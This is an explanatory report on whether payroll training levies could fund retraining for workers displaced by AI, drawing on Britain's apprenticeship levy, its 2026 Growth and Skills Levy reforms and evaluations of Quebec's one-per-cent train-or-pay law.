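# Training levies as a way to fund worker transitions from AI productivity gains: the evidence and the alternatives

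## How a training levy works and how to judge one

A training levy is a compulsory charge on employers, usually a percentage of payroll, that a government reserves for training. Brazil began the practice in the 1940s, other Latin American countries copied it, and UNESCO's *Global review of training funds* covers levy schemes in 75 countries. The rates are small. Italy charges 0.3% of payroll and Ireland 1%, according to Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency.

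Governments set up training levies to pay for colleges or to push firms to train their staff. If AI lets firms produce more while eliminating some of their jobs, a charge on employers might also help the workers who lose those jobs move into new work. Whether it could do so depends on where the money goes, which varies widely among existing schemes, and on who ultimately bears the cost, which economists have debated for decades.

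### From payroll to course

Take a firm that owes £1 of levy for every £100 it pays in wages, and follow that pound.

Under a plain earmarked tax, the money goes to a tax office or a national training fund, which passes it to public colleges and training centres. The firm gets nothing back directly, though it may later hire someone the colleges trained. *Funding Mechanisms for Financing Vocational Training* (Ziderman, 2016) therefore treats the tax as cost sharing, in which employers pay part of the cost of training because they gain from trained recruits. Sixteen of the seventeen levy countries in Latin America and the Caribbean mainly follow this pattern. Its weakness is that the levy may not increase total spending on training. Some governments have cut their own training budgets as the levy money came in, and others have absorbed the levy into general revenue.

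In a levy-grant scheme, firms pay a levy into a fund and can claim grants from it for training. A firm picks an eligible course, pays for it, sends the fund its paperwork and receives a grant. Some funds cap the grant at a share of the levy the firm has paid, so the firm can at most recover its levy. Others let firms that train heavily receive more than they paid in, at the expense of firms that train little. Ziderman calls this cost redistribution and finds it more common than the capped arrangement. Unclaimed money stays in the fund or lapses. Under the early rules of Britain's apprenticeship levy, employers had 24 months to use their money (OECD, 2018).

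In a train-or-pay scheme, which France adopted in 1971 and Quebec later, the law sets a share of its payroll that each firm must spend on training. The firm chooses the training, keeps the receipts, and pays the state only the shortfall, so it doesn't have to pay first and claim the money back later. Gospel and Casey (2012), in *Understanding Training Levies*, a study for a British government skills agency, note that this gives firms more discretion and the body running the levy less control.

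An individual learning account lets the worker choose the training. The fund records the pound as training credit in the worker's name and pays the provider of the chosen course. The credit moves with the worker between jobs. An account is only a way of paying money out, so in principle any tax could fund it.

Levy designs differ greatly in how well they reach displaced workers. A dismissed worker has no employer to file a claim, so a levy-grant or train-or-pay scheme reaches that worker only if a separate rule sets money aside. A public college can admit anyone, and an account holder keeps the credit after the job ends. But Ziderman reports that 34 of the 61 countries with levies mainly use them to get firms to train their own staff, so most existing practice serves people who still have a job.

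The base of the charge varies less than the route. Nearly every country uses payroll, but Egypt's levy falls on company profits, Botswana's on turnover, and Denmark's is a fixed sum per worker. Jordan opened its national fund in 2008 with a 1% tax on net profits and replaced it the next year with work-permit fees for migrants. The choice of base matters a good deal to the economic case, and there is a separate worry that a charge on pay brings in less as automation shrinks the pay bill.

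### Why firms might train too little

The usual argument for levies is that firms train too little because they fear poaching. A firm that trains a welder may lose that welder to a rival that spent nothing on training, so each firm holds back and the industry runs short of welders. The British economist Alison Wolf, quoted in a 2015 Association of Colleges paper on the website of the education magazine Tes, wrote that apprenticeship levies "remove the free-rider problem" because firms without apprentices help to subsidise firms that have them.

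Becker's theory of human capital implies that this problem should not exist. The American economist Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, separated specific skills, which are useful only in the firm that teaches them, from general skills, which the worker can take elsewhere. Suppose many firms compete for workers. Once general training makes a worker more productive, rivals will bid the wage up to the new level of output, and the firm that did the teaching keeps none of the gain. Becker concludes that such a firm will teach general skills only when it bears none of the cost. The trainee pays instead, by accepting a lower wage:

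wage during training = what the worker could have produced − cost of training

A worker who could produce £30,000 in a year, and whose training costs £5,000 in teaching and lost output, earns £25,000 that year. If the training lifts output to £33,000, the wage then rises to £33,000 at whichever firm the worker chooses, so nobody loses anything when the worker leaves. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, recounts that two British economists, Lees and Chiplin, concluded in 1970 that Becker had exposed the poaching argument as a fallacy and that Britain's levies of the time had no economic justification. On this view, the remaining problem is that workers may be unable to afford the year on £25,000, and banks will not lend against skills they cannot repossess. The remedy is better loans for trainees, with no need to charge firms.

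Contrary to Becker's account, firms do pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) cites German apprenticeships, which follow a national curriculum and end in an outside exam. A 1991 survey put the gross cost at almost 30,000 marks per apprentice a year, against output worth about 12,000. These figures depend on how the apprentice's work and the trainers' time are valued. Under the most cautious assumptions, the average firm gained, but firms with more than 500 employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice. American temporary-help agencies are a clearer example because they teach typing and computing for free to people who have no obligation to stay.

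Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. Changing jobs takes time and effort, other employers cannot easily see how able a worker is, and minimum wages and union agreements raise pay more at the bottom than at the top. Training can therefore raise a worker's output by more than it raises their wage, which economists call wage compression. The firm keeps the difference, so it pays for training up to the point where one more pound spent on training adds one pound to that difference. Booth and Zoega, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, reply that compression makes firms more willing to pay but that firms can have reason to pay without it. The dispute does not much affect the argument for a levy, which requires only that employers keep part of the gain.

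Once employers keep part of the gain from training, poaching becomes a problem again. Suppose a course costs £2,700 and raises a worker's output by £3,000, all in the following year. The worker's wage rises by £1,800, and whoever employs the worker keeps the other £1,200. If the firm that pays for the training has a 60% chance of keeping the worker, it expects to gain only £720. Together, the firm and the worker expect to gain £2,520, which is less than the cost, so the course does not happen even though it would raise output by more than it costs. The other £480 is the expected gain of a future employer, who has no part in the decision.

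Stevens modelled both failures together, the worker's lack of credit and the employer's loss of profit when trainees leave, and asked which policies would help. If the state regulates how much training firms provide, or subsidises it from a tax on profits (the two are equivalent in the model), training rises and both firms and workers can be better off, whichever failure is to blame. In the example, a subsidy of about £480 funded by the tax on profits lowers the cost to what the worker and employer are willing to pay, so the course goes ahead. Firms can gain even when the only failure is that workers cannot borrow, because more training means more skilled people to hire. No firm can achieve this alone, because it would lose its trainees to other firms.

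Stevens treats a levy in proportion to wages differently, as a tax on the trained worker's later pay that makes the training cheaper now by the same amount. In effect, it is a compulsory loan. It helps workers who could not otherwise borrow, and it reduces the loss if the training turns out badly, because those who earn less repay less. It makes no difference to a worker who could have borrowed anyway. In the example, the training firm still counts on £720, the future employer's £480 is still left out of the decision, and the course still does not happen. So the kind of levy most countries use does not solve Wolf's free-rider problem. Stevens finds such levies "entirely defensible" as an answer to credit constraints and would prefer one that taxed profits too.

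The result has limits. Stevens assumes that all employees benefit equally from the training. If firms must raise trainees' pay steeply to attract more of them, the firms' gains shrink and can become losses. The trainees in the model are unskilled newcomers without an employer, unlike a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has lost a job. Stevens also leaves out a cause of under-training that may matter more when technology is changing. Workers hesitate to learn a skill until firms have bought the machines that need it, and firms hesitate to buy the machines until they can find workers who have the skill.

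The argument about wages and profits depends on incidence, meaning who finally bears a tax, regardless of who hands over the money. Employers can respond to a payroll levy by holding down pay or raising prices. Gospel and Casey add that the burden may spread unevenly, so that unskilled workers who receive no training end up subsidising skilled colleagues who do. Where that happens, the levy does more than Stevens's model allows, because trained workers get a true subsidy, but the untrained pay for it. This is awkward for a policy meant to share the gains from AI, since a levy that employers recover through lower wages takes little from the owners of the firms that profit.

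### Four tests for a levy

Theory does not settle whether a particular scheme works, so the following sections assess each one on take-up, capture, earnings and administrative burden. Take-up is the share of eligible firms, workers or funds that the scheme reaches. Large firms have staff to fill in claims. Gospel and Casey warn that a levy may amount to a tax on small firms without such staff, although their own interviews in three British industries found no clear advantage for large or small firms. For AI transitions, the main measure of take-up is the share of displaced workers who get a training course.

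Another test is capture, which is whether the money goes to the wrong people, even if it reaches many. In employer capture, levy money serves the paying firms' existing plans and favoured staff instead of the scheme's stated purpose. In provider capture, course sellers absorb the subsidy by raising their prices. Employers often feel entitled to the money because they paid it in. Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London call that reasoning misguided. They argue that if subsidies differ between firms at all, the larger subsidies should go to firms that face the biggest obstacles to training, which may well be small firms that pay no levy.

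The test of capture also covers two kinds of loss, deadweight and substitution. Deadweight is public or levy money spent on training that would have happened without it. Suppose a fund subsidises 100 courses at £1,000 each, 70 of which firms had already planned. The fund has spent £100,000 to get 30 extra courses, or £3,333 for each one. Substitution is the replacement of one kind of training with another that the scheme recognises, with little change in the total. If firms dropped informal coaching that taught much the same thing as 10 of those 30 courses, only 20 are new, at £5,000 each. Ziderman also lists a cruder practice, repackaging, in which firms rewrite the description of training they already provide so that it qualifies. Gospel and Casey suggest that planning meetings can be relabelled as training in this way.

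The size of these leaks is hard to establish. Most of the 26 employers whom Gospel and Casey interviewed denied any deadweight and felt that they were paying for training in a different way. That is weak evidence, since the interviews lasted about twenty minutes, the levy operators supplied the lists of firms, and employers could only guess what they would otherwise have done. Substitution is even harder to see. Black, Skipper and Smith (2023), in *Firm Training*, point out that almost everything economists know about training inside firms comes from surveys, and that the categories are inconsistent. In a leading international survey, the same course can count as formal training for a worker who finishes the qualification and as informal for one who stops halfway. A fund's records show which courses it paid for, but not whether a supervisor stopped teaching.

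The test that matters most to a worker is whether people who went through the scheme later earn more, or find work sooner, than they otherwise would have. Earnings only partly measure what training is worth to the economy, because productivity can rise by more than pay. Acemoglu and Pischke cite two American surveys in which employers rated the productivity gain from training at ten times the wage gain. The ratings were subjective, so the exact figure is unreliable, but they suggest that a levy could raise output while barely raising pay, which would fail displaced workers who need a wage.

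The last test is administrative burden, which covers the fund's costs of collecting, inspecting and paying out, and the firm's costs of keeping records and making claims. Gospel and Casey judged the costs of collecting the levy and paying the grants in their three schemes "real, but not substantial". Each scheme served a single industry that its operators knew well, so inspection may cost a national fund more. There is also a trade-off with capture, because tighter inspection catches more repackaging but adds paperwork that drives small firms away.

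### How researchers tell what a levy changed

Two of the four tests, capture and earnings, require an estimate of how many courses firms would have run, and how much workers would have earned, without the levy. Gospel and Casey's 2012 literature review found few good statistical studies, though the scattered evidence tended to show some increase in training.

The standard way to estimate a levy's effect is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a province introduces a levy, and over the next few years the share of its workers who take a course rises from 20% to 26%. A boom might explain the rise, so the researcher looks at a neighbouring province without a levy, where the share rose from 18% to 22% over the same years. The researcher uses the neighbour's rise of 4 percentage points as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and subtracts it from the first province's rise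 of 6 points to get an estimated effect of 2 points.

The two provinces can start at different levels, but the comparison works only if both would have risen by the same amount without the levy. No one can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two moved together in earlier years, which helps but doesn't settle the matter. Acemoglu and Pischke give an example of a bad comparison from research on minimum wages. Neumark and Wascher (1998) compared the training of young workers across American states, using older workers and an earlier year as benchmarks. Their estimate implied that California's high minimum wage had cut training among people aged 20 to 24 by 3.2 percentage points. Only about 30% of that age group earned little enough to be affected by the minimum, so training among those workers must have fallen by more than 10 points. But fewer than 3% of comparable workers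 in low-minimum states received any training, so the implied fall was impossible, at more than three times the share who would have been trained.

National levies are also hard to evaluate because they take effect in every region on the same day, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. Where small firms are exempt, researchers can compare firms on either side of the threshold. Britain's levy, for instance, is 0.5% of an employer's pay bill, minus a £15,000 allowance, so only employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million pay it, as Tolley's *Growth and skills levy (apprenticeship levy)* explains. A firm just under that threshold is a reasonable comparison for one just over it, provided that it has not held down its pay bill to avoid the levy.

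## Britain's apprenticeship levy

Britain charged employers for training and subsidised them to train long before it set up its present levy in 2017. The Industrial Training Act 1964 let ministers create a training board for each industry, and each board ran a levy-grant scheme. Lees and Chiplin thought Becker's work had left these levies without a justification. Ministers closed most of the boards in the early 1980s, but the construction board survived. It charges building firms 0.35% of their employees' pay and 1.25% of what they pay to subcontractors whose tax they deduct. A large builder now pays both this levy and the national one.

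Later, the government subsidised training without charging employers a levy. Under the Employer Training Pilots, which began in parts of England in 2002, firms could send staff with few qualifications on free or cheap courses, and the state compensated the firms for the lost working hours. Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2011), in *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers*, compared training in pilot areas and other areas before and after the scheme began. They found no statistically significant rise in training over the first three years and concluded that deadweight was high. The government had already extended the scheme across England in 2006 as Train to Gain. A levy that hands money back to employers carries the same risk, because it also lowers the price of courses that firms might have bought without help.

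### The rules from 2017

The apprenticeship levy began in April 2017 at 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. A firm with a £5 million pay bill owes £10,000 a year, and one with a £100 million pay bill owes £485,000. HMRC, the tax authority, collects the levy along with other payroll taxes. Only 2% of employers pay it, according to *Alan Milburn Review* (2026), a blog post from UVAC, which represents universities offering apprenticeships. Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*, counted just under 17,000 levy accounts a year in the scheme's early years.

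Every quarter HMRC works out what share of an employer's pay bill goes to people living in England, and each month that share of the levy enters the employer's online account. Until August 2026 the government added 10%. The employer chooses an approved apprenticeship and a training provider, and the provider draws its fee from the account, up to a maximum that the government sets for each course. Under the original rules, money expired if the employer had not spent it after 24 months. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own apprenticeship systems.

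Levy money can pay only for training and assessment, not for apprentices' wages, travel or the cost of setting up an apprenticeship (Department for Education, *How are apprenticeships funded and what is the apprenticeship levy*, 2023). This makes it cheaper for a firm to use the money on existing staff than on new recruits. The levy account covers the course in either case, but a firm that takes on an 18-year-old must also pay another salary, while a firm that enrols one of its managers is already paying the salary. Because unspent money expires, the firm also has reason to enrol somebody even if the course is worth much less than it costs.

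Smaller employers have no levy account. The state at first paid 90% of their training costs, then 95% from April 2019. Levy payers got the same terms once their accounts were empty. They could also transfer up to 10% of their money, later 25%, to other firms such as their suppliers. Loughborough University's *Apprenticeship funding explained* describes expired levy money as returning to the Treasury to support apprenticeships in smaller businesses. Smaller firms therefore stand to benefit when large ones leave some of their money unspent.

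### What changed in the firms that paid

Patrignani and colleagues, economists at the consultancy London Economics and the University of Sheffield, linked three sets of records to study the levy's effects. Training providers' reports to the government cover every apprentice and other publicly funded learner, the national business register lists each firm's size and industry, and the levy accounts show who paid and what they spent. The team matched about 95% of apprenticeships to a firm and compared the academic year 2015/16, before the levy, with 2018/19. Their main measure was training intensity, the number of people starting a course in a year divided by the number of employees.

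Total apprenticeship starts fell over that period, from around 500,000 a year to about 390,000. Intermediate apprenticeships, set at the level of the exams English pupils take at 16, fell from up to 60% of starts to 37%. Higher apprenticeships, which run from one step above school-leaving exams to master's degrees, rose from 4% to 19%.

Firms that paid the levy kept up their training better than firms that did not. Among firms with 50 to 249 staff, the share with at least one new apprentice rose from 48% to 55% for payers and fell from 36% to 25% for non-payers. Payers also cut intermediate apprenticeships less than non-payers did and expanded higher apprenticeships faster. To compare similar firms, Patrignani and colleagues grouped them by size and by how heavily they had trained in 2015/16, then used difference-in-differences within each band. Payers did better in every band and at every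 level of apprenticeship.

The biggest differences, of up to 4 percentage points, were among firms with fewer than 50 staff, but these are the least reliable. A firm that small would owe the levy only if it paid its staff more than £60,000 each on average. Many of these payers are probably parts of larger companies that the business register lists separately, so we can learn little from comparing them with independent small businesses.

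A narrower and more useful comparison is between payers with pay bills of £3 million to £8 million, who owed at most £25,000 a year, and similar firms matched to them from below the threshold. This sample has about 3,360 payers and 55,200 non-payers.

| Type of training | Payers' starts per 100 staff, 2016 | Non-payers' starts per 100 staff, 2016 | Payers' gain relative to non-payers by 2019 (percentage points) |
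|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate apprenticeships | 1.2 | 1.1 | about 0.2 |
| Advanced apprenticeships | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Higher apprenticeships | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Together the three gains come to about half a percentage point, or one more apprentice a year in a firm of 200 people. The gains in intermediate and advanced apprenticeships are smaller falls, because both groups of firms were cutting back.

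The levy may not have caused even this modest difference, as Patrignani and colleagues acknowledge. A firm at the threshold owes nothing, and each extra £1 million of pay adds only £5,000 to the charge, a fraction of the cost of one apprentice. Firms just above the threshold therefore had little more reason to train than firms just below it. In the same years, the government also replaced the old course frameworks, set a minimum apprenticeship length of 12 months and required apprentices to spend a fifth of their time in off-the-job training. Some of the shift to higher levels would probably have happened without a levy.

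The non-payers are also a doubtful comparison group. State funding for their apprentices ran short, and some may have wanted apprentices but could not get it. If so, part of the gap reflects that shortage. The team's definition of a payer may inflate the estimate further, because one of its two criteria was having started at least one levy-funded apprentice during the period. Firms that took on apprentices were therefore more likely to count as payers.

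A second method compares firms that already trained heavily with firms that trained little, separately among levy payers and non-payers. If the levy works, light trainers should catch up, because heavy trainers would mostly swap levy money for other funding. Light trainers did catch up, but at least as much among firms that paid no levy. Patrignani and colleagues point instead to the heavy trainers. Among small firms, heavy trainers' advanced starts fell relative to those of light trainers by 15.9 points where the firms paid no levy and by 7.4 points where they did, which suggests that levy money softened the fall. But some of the fall would be expected from sorting firms by a single year's recruitment, because a small firm that takes on three apprentices one year is likely to take on fewer in a later year, whatever the tax rules.

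In 2018/19, almost £2.4 billion went into employers' levy accounts, and employers spent £716 million, equal to about 30% of that amount. An average of £137,000 went into each account and £42,000 was spent. Employers had two years to use each payment, so the other 70% had not necessarily expired, but this was a slow start for a scheme meant to push firms into training.

### The charge of employer capture

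Critics accept that large employers use the levy but object to what they spend it on. EDSK, an education think tank, calculated in 2020 that £1.2 billion of levy money had gone on courses it regarded as wrongly labelled apprenticeships, including management training for experienced staff. That total depends on EDSK's own view of what counts as an apprenticeship. An early survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, provides more direct evidence of relabelling. Nearly half of levy payers expected to rebadge training they already provided, although the survey did not record whether they went on to do so.

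The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, makes a similar criticism in *Flex and match*, saying that large firms often use apprenticeships to spend their levy funds on higher-level training for older, existing staff. It also points out that employers' investment in training has fallen by 26% since 2005. Much of that period came before the levy, so the levy cannot explain the whole fall, but it does not seem to have reversed it either.

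The ages of apprentices fit the complaint. In *Staying the course*, a report for the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite (2026) calculate that apprenticeship starts by people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by 35% since the levy began. People aged 25 or over made up 51.3% of starts in 2024/25. The government agrees with much of the complaint, and its factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026) acknowledges that employers use some apprenticeships mainly as professional development for established staff aged 25 and over.

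It is harder to judge whether small firms lose out. The fall from 36% to 25% in the share of medium-sized non-payers taking on apprentices and the shortage of state money for small firms both suggest that they do. UVAC argues instead that public employers that pay the levy, such as the NHS, are subsidising smaller organisations, whose apprentices the state funds at 95%. These views can both be true, because the subsidy for each funded apprentice at a small firm is generous but the budget limits how many apprentices are funded.

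The main evidence in the levy's defence comes from Patrignani and colleagues, who found no sign that firms cut other training to make room for apprenticeships. Compared with non-payers, payers' other training barely changed in most groups, and it rose in manufacturing, construction and services. But their data cover only publicly funded training, so the finding doesn't rule out the critics' main charge, that firms relabel existing training as apprenticeships. If a bank used to pay for a management course itself and now puts the same managers through a levy-funded apprenticeship, the data would include new apprentices and no fall in other training.

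UVAC has a better reply to the complaint about age. It argues that skills policy has to serve people of all ages, since 80% of the workforce of 2035 was already in work in 2025. A 45-year-old who learns a new trade through the levy is a success for any scheme meant to help workers through technological change. The age figures show that employers steered the money away from school leavers, which matters if the purpose is to get young people into work. But nobody in this debate has a good estimate of how much of the training employers would have bought anyway, and the age figures don't provide one.

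### The Growth and Skills Levy

The government is turning the apprenticeship levy into a Growth and Skills Levy, which changes how employers in England can spend the money. The rate and the £3 million threshold have not changed, according to *Apprenticeship levy unchanged*, a note from the accountancy body ACCA. The new rules favour young people and make older apprentices more expensive for some employers.

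The government stopped paying for most master's-level apprenticeships in January 2026. It still funds them for people aged 16 to 21 and for a few other groups, such as care leavers. It had said in *Prime Minister overhauls apprenticeships to support opportunity* that these courses often went to older or already well-qualified staff. In September 2026 it also withdrew funding for new starts on 16 other apprenticeships, including those for team leaders, operations managers and chartered managers. Employers can still pay for these themselves.

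The terms for levy payers tightened on 1 August 2026. The 10% top-up ended, and money entering an account now expires after 12 months. Once an account is empty, the employer must pay 25% of the cost of training an apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5%. The table gives the shares in force at the end of 2026, which apply up to the maximum price for each course. UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026), a minister's written answer of 27 November, confirms the shares for older apprentices.

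| Employer | Apprentice under 25 | Apprentice 25 or over | Short course, employee 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy payer with money in its account | Account pays | Account pays | Account pays |
| Levy payer with an empty account | State pays all | State 75%, employer 25% | State 75%, employer 25% |
| Employer that pays no levy | State pays all | State 95%, employer 5% | State pays all |

The short courses in the last column, called apprenticeship units, are the most relevant change for workers whose jobs are changing. They started in April 2026 and take 30 to 140 hours over at most 16 weeks. Three of the first ten, all labelled "AI leadership", deal with AI: one covers adopting, buying and governing it, one covers delivering it and reorganising around it, and one covers strategy. The others teach skills such as mechanised welding and installing solar panels or vehicle chargers. Under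 the government's *Apprenticeship unit technical funding guide* (2026), providers receive 30% of the price after teaching 30% of the hours, and the rest only when the learner finishes and passes. This is a sensible way to discourage providers from enrolling people and then neglecting them.

Displaced workers cannot use these courses, which the Department for Education's *Apprenticeship units* limits to people aged 19 and over who already have a job. It directs employers who want to train someone for a new occupation towards full apprenticeships. So a bookkeeper who loses a job to software can benefit from the levy only if an employer takes them on as a new apprentice. Hiring payments do not help, because employers get them only for recruiting young people.

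In a written answer of 12 November (UK Parliament, *Growth and Skills Levy*, 2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood said the changes would also help older workers retrain. She cited the short courses, a cut in the minimum length of an apprenticeship to eight months for people with relevant experience, and looser English and maths requirements for adults. The last two would make it easier for adults to finish an apprenticeship but would not help them find one.

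The rules may soon favour young apprentices even more. *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices* (Camden, 2026) reported in October that ministers were planning to make levy payers pay 25% of the cost of older apprentices even when their accounts still hold money. The change could start in September 2027. In November a review of youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn recommended higher employer contributions for older apprentices (Camden, 2026, *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people*). The government has not yet said which of Milburn's proposals it will accept. *The Milburn review's proposals on apprenticeships miss the bigger economic picture* (Crawford-Lee, 2026) objects that they would reduce opportunities for people aged 25 and over. That would be a serious drawback if the aim were to fund transitions from AI, since most of the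 people who need to change occupation will be adults.

Most of the official figures come from before the August changes. Apprenticeship Guide's *New Department for Education data signals growing opportunity for employers and schools* reports 353,500 starts in the 2024/25 academic year, up 4.1%. The Department for Education's *Apprenticeships* (2026) reports 308,770 starts from August 2025 to April 2026, 8.7% more than a year earlier. Starts by people aged 25 and over rose steeply. Higher apprenticeships accounted for 126,660 starts, or 41%, compared with 19% in 2018/19. The Department for Education attributes 67.3% of all starts to money from levy accounts.

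Part of the recent rise came from a rush to beat the January deadline on master's-level courses. Chowen reported in *Apprenticeships for under 19s still sinking* that people over 25 took half of the new apprenticeships between August and January. The share going to people under 19 fell below 24%, after staying around 28% since 2021. The number of new apprentices under 19 also fell by 5%, so the rush explains only part of the shift. The full-year figures are due on 10 December 2026, but it will take longer to see whether the new rules bring back young apprentices or only reduce the number of older ones.

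### Who bears the cost and who earns more

The levy now raises roughly £4 billion a year across the United Kingdom. England's apprenticeship budget for 2025/26 was £3 billion, the largest since the levy began, according to the trade magazine Building. Part of the difference is the share that goes to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the government also does not pass all of the proceeds on to training. The Treasury can hold money back because the levy is a tax, not a fund that belongs to employers or workers. Milburn wants the Treasury to stop withholding what Camden puts at hundreds of millions of pounds.

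Much of that tax probably comes out of wages. When the government announced the levy, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts, assumed that employers would recover the cost through lower pay. In October 2024, when the government raised employers' National Insurance, a much larger payroll tax, the OBR assumed that 76% of the cost would fall on real wages after the first year. If the same share applied to the levy, workers would bear about £3 billion of the £4 billion.

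These are forecasting assumptions, and the levy might work differently. Most employers don't pay it, so a large firm that held down wages to recover the cost could lose staff to smaller rivals. More of the cost would then fall on its owners or customers. But the owners of highly automated firms may avoid the levy, because a firm with few staff and a pay bill under £3 million pays nothing, however large its profits.

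It is less clear how much trained workers gain. Patrignani and colleagues counted apprenticeship starts but did not track pay. Cavaglia, McNally and Ventura (2020), in *Do Apprenticeships Pay?*, studied young people in England who started apprenticeships before the levy existed. They found that the apprentices earned more in early adulthood than similar people with other vocational qualifications. Men gained much more than women, largely because they trained in better-paid trades. These findings are a poor guide to the levy's effects, because growth under the levy has been among older and often well-paid staff taking higher-level courses. Managers who take a course through their firm may get a pay rise, but they might have got it anyway.

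Many apprentices also never finish. Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite put the completion rate at 65.4%, and at 62.0% for people in the most deprived areas. Their research covered more than 300 young apprentices, including 100 who had dropped out. Common reasons for leaving were weak line managers, heavy workloads and training irrelevant to the job. Low pay drove out some of those from poorer families, while others took weekend jobs or borrowed money to get by. A displaced worker who started again as an apprentice would also face low pay, often with a mortgage or children to support, and employers cannot spend levy funds on wages.

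## Quebec's law that firms train or pay

Quebec has a train-or-pay scheme instead of a levy like Britain's. Employers above a certain size must spend at least 1% of payroll on training each year or pay the shortfall into a provincial training fund. A firm with a payroll of $3 million (sums in this section are in Canadian dollars) must spend $30,000. If it can document only $18,000, it owes the fund $12,000.

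Quebec's government has twice exempted some smaller employers from this requirement while keeping it for larger ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the two groups did next, which national levies rarely allow.

### The rule and who must follow it

Quebec's National Assembly passed the law in June 1995, modelling it on France's older requirement that firms spend on training. *The Effects of a Training Levy on Training Characteristics and Outcomes* (Gagnon and Smith, 2013) reports that Quebec employers were then training much less than employers elsewhere in Canada, and that a tax credit for training had brought mixed results. To count under the law, training must have an objective, follow a plan, and build skills that the job requires or that other employers recognise. Coaching by a colleague can count only if the firm writes a training plan for it and sets its length.

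The government lowered the payroll threshold and later raised it. The figures in the table come from *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie, 2012) and *Rapport d'évaluation* (Savard and Blais, 2020), an evaluation for Quebec's employment ministry.

| From | Payroll above which the law applies | Employers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $1 million | not given |
| 1997 | $500,000 | not given |
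| 1998 | $250,000 | about 35,000 |
| 2004 | $1 million | 10,832, down from 37,346 in 2003 |
| 2015 | $2 million | 8,856, down from 17,667 in 2014 |

The 2004 change removed seven in ten employers from the law, although most private-sector employees still worked for a firm that it covered.

Small firms had found the 1% requirement hardest to meet. Between 2000 and 2003, 87% to 88% of firms with payrolls over $1 million met it, but only 68% to 70% of firms with payrolls between $250,000 and $500,000 did. Firms that fell short often said that training brought few benefits for its cost, or that they feared losing workers after training them. In 2004, 1,169 firms paid a total of $14.6 million for missing the target, an average of about $12,500 each. The province spent such payments on research into training policy and on training projects that workplaces proposed.

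The law required little training spending from a small firm but considerable paperwork. One per cent of a $300,000 payroll is $3,000, perhaps the price of a course or two. To prove it had spent the money, the firm had to work out which expenses qualified, keep records and report to the tax authority. *Approaching its 15th anniversary, 'one-per-cent training law' seen as one more tax*, in the trade magazine Canadian HR Reporter, adds that trainers needed a certificate from Emploi-Québec, the provincial employment agency. Daniel Kelly of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business told a parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that small firms mostly train informally, that governments cannot measure this, and that small firms therefore end up just paying the tax. The compliance figures suggest that he was right about a minority of small firms. The government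 said in its June 2003 budget that the rule produced more paperwork than training for smaller employers, and the exemption took effect on 1 January 2004.

### What happened when firms no longer had to train

Benoit Dostie, an economist at the business school HEC Montréal, treated the exemption as a natural experiment. Firms with payrolls between $250,000 and $1 million were no longer subject to the law, while smaller firms had never been subject to it and larger firms still were. If the law had been making firms train, the medium-sized ones should have cut back on training after 2003 while the others changed little.

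The data come from a Statistics Canada survey that began in 1999 with about 5,400 workplaces across the country. Employers reported how many of their staff had received each of two kinds of training in the past year. Classroom training had a set format and content, and usually an outside instructor. On-the-job training was informal teaching by a colleague or supervisor. Dostie used classroom training as a stand-in for the training the law recognised. The table gives the average share of employees who received each kind in the last full year before the exemption and the first full year after it.

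| Workplaces, by payroll | Classroom, 2003 | Classroom, 2005 | On the job, 2003 | On the job, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, under $250,000 | 12.0% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Quebec, $250,000 to $1 million | 34.7% | 23.1% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| Quebec, over $1 million | 46.0% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| Ontario, under $250,000 | 12.1% | 17.6% | 30.9% | 36.2% |
| Ontario, $250,000 to $1 million | 32.8% | 30.2% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
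| Ontario, over $1 million | 39.7% | 33.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% |

Medium-sized Quebec workplaces cut classroom training by a third, far more than anyone else in the province, and on-the-job training rose by 7 points.

Dostie then estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, using three earlier survey years as the "before" period. Compared with smaller and larger Quebec workplaces, the newly exempt ones cut the share of staff in classroom training by 9.9 percentage points. Their on-the-job training rose by 3.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On these figures alone, the law had partly worked, because exempt firms replaced only about a third of the classroom training they dropped.

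That comparison would mislead if something else had affected medium-sized firms in those years, such as a rise in interest rates that made it harder for them to pay for training. Dostie therefore took the change in medium-sized Quebec workplaces relative to other Quebec workplaces and subtracted the corresponding change in Ontario, a neighbouring province with a similar mix of industries and no such law. This gives a fall of 7.1 points in classroom training and a rise of 10.9 points in on-the-job training. The rise in on-the-job training is much larger than in the first comparison because such training in Ontario grew less in medium-sized workplaces than in smaller or larger ones.

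The published article of the same name, Dostie (2015), concludes that the policy had no impact on the level of training and led firms to swap one kind for another. This is the clearest evidence that any levy has caused such substitution. Firms sent staff on courses they could declare while the law applied, then went back to teaching people at work when it stopped applying.

The evidence that training shifted from the classroom to the job is stronger than the evidence that the total stayed the same. With Ontario included, the statistical margin on the rise in on-the-job training runs from almost nothing to about 21 points, and the fall in classroom training is significant only by a lenient standard. Together, the two changes give a net loss of 6 points in the comparison within Quebec and a net gain of 4 points in the comparison with Ontario, so whether the total rose or fell depends on which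 comparison one trusts. Both sums also count people rather than hours, so an employee who attended a three-day course counts the same as one who had an hour's help from a supervisor.

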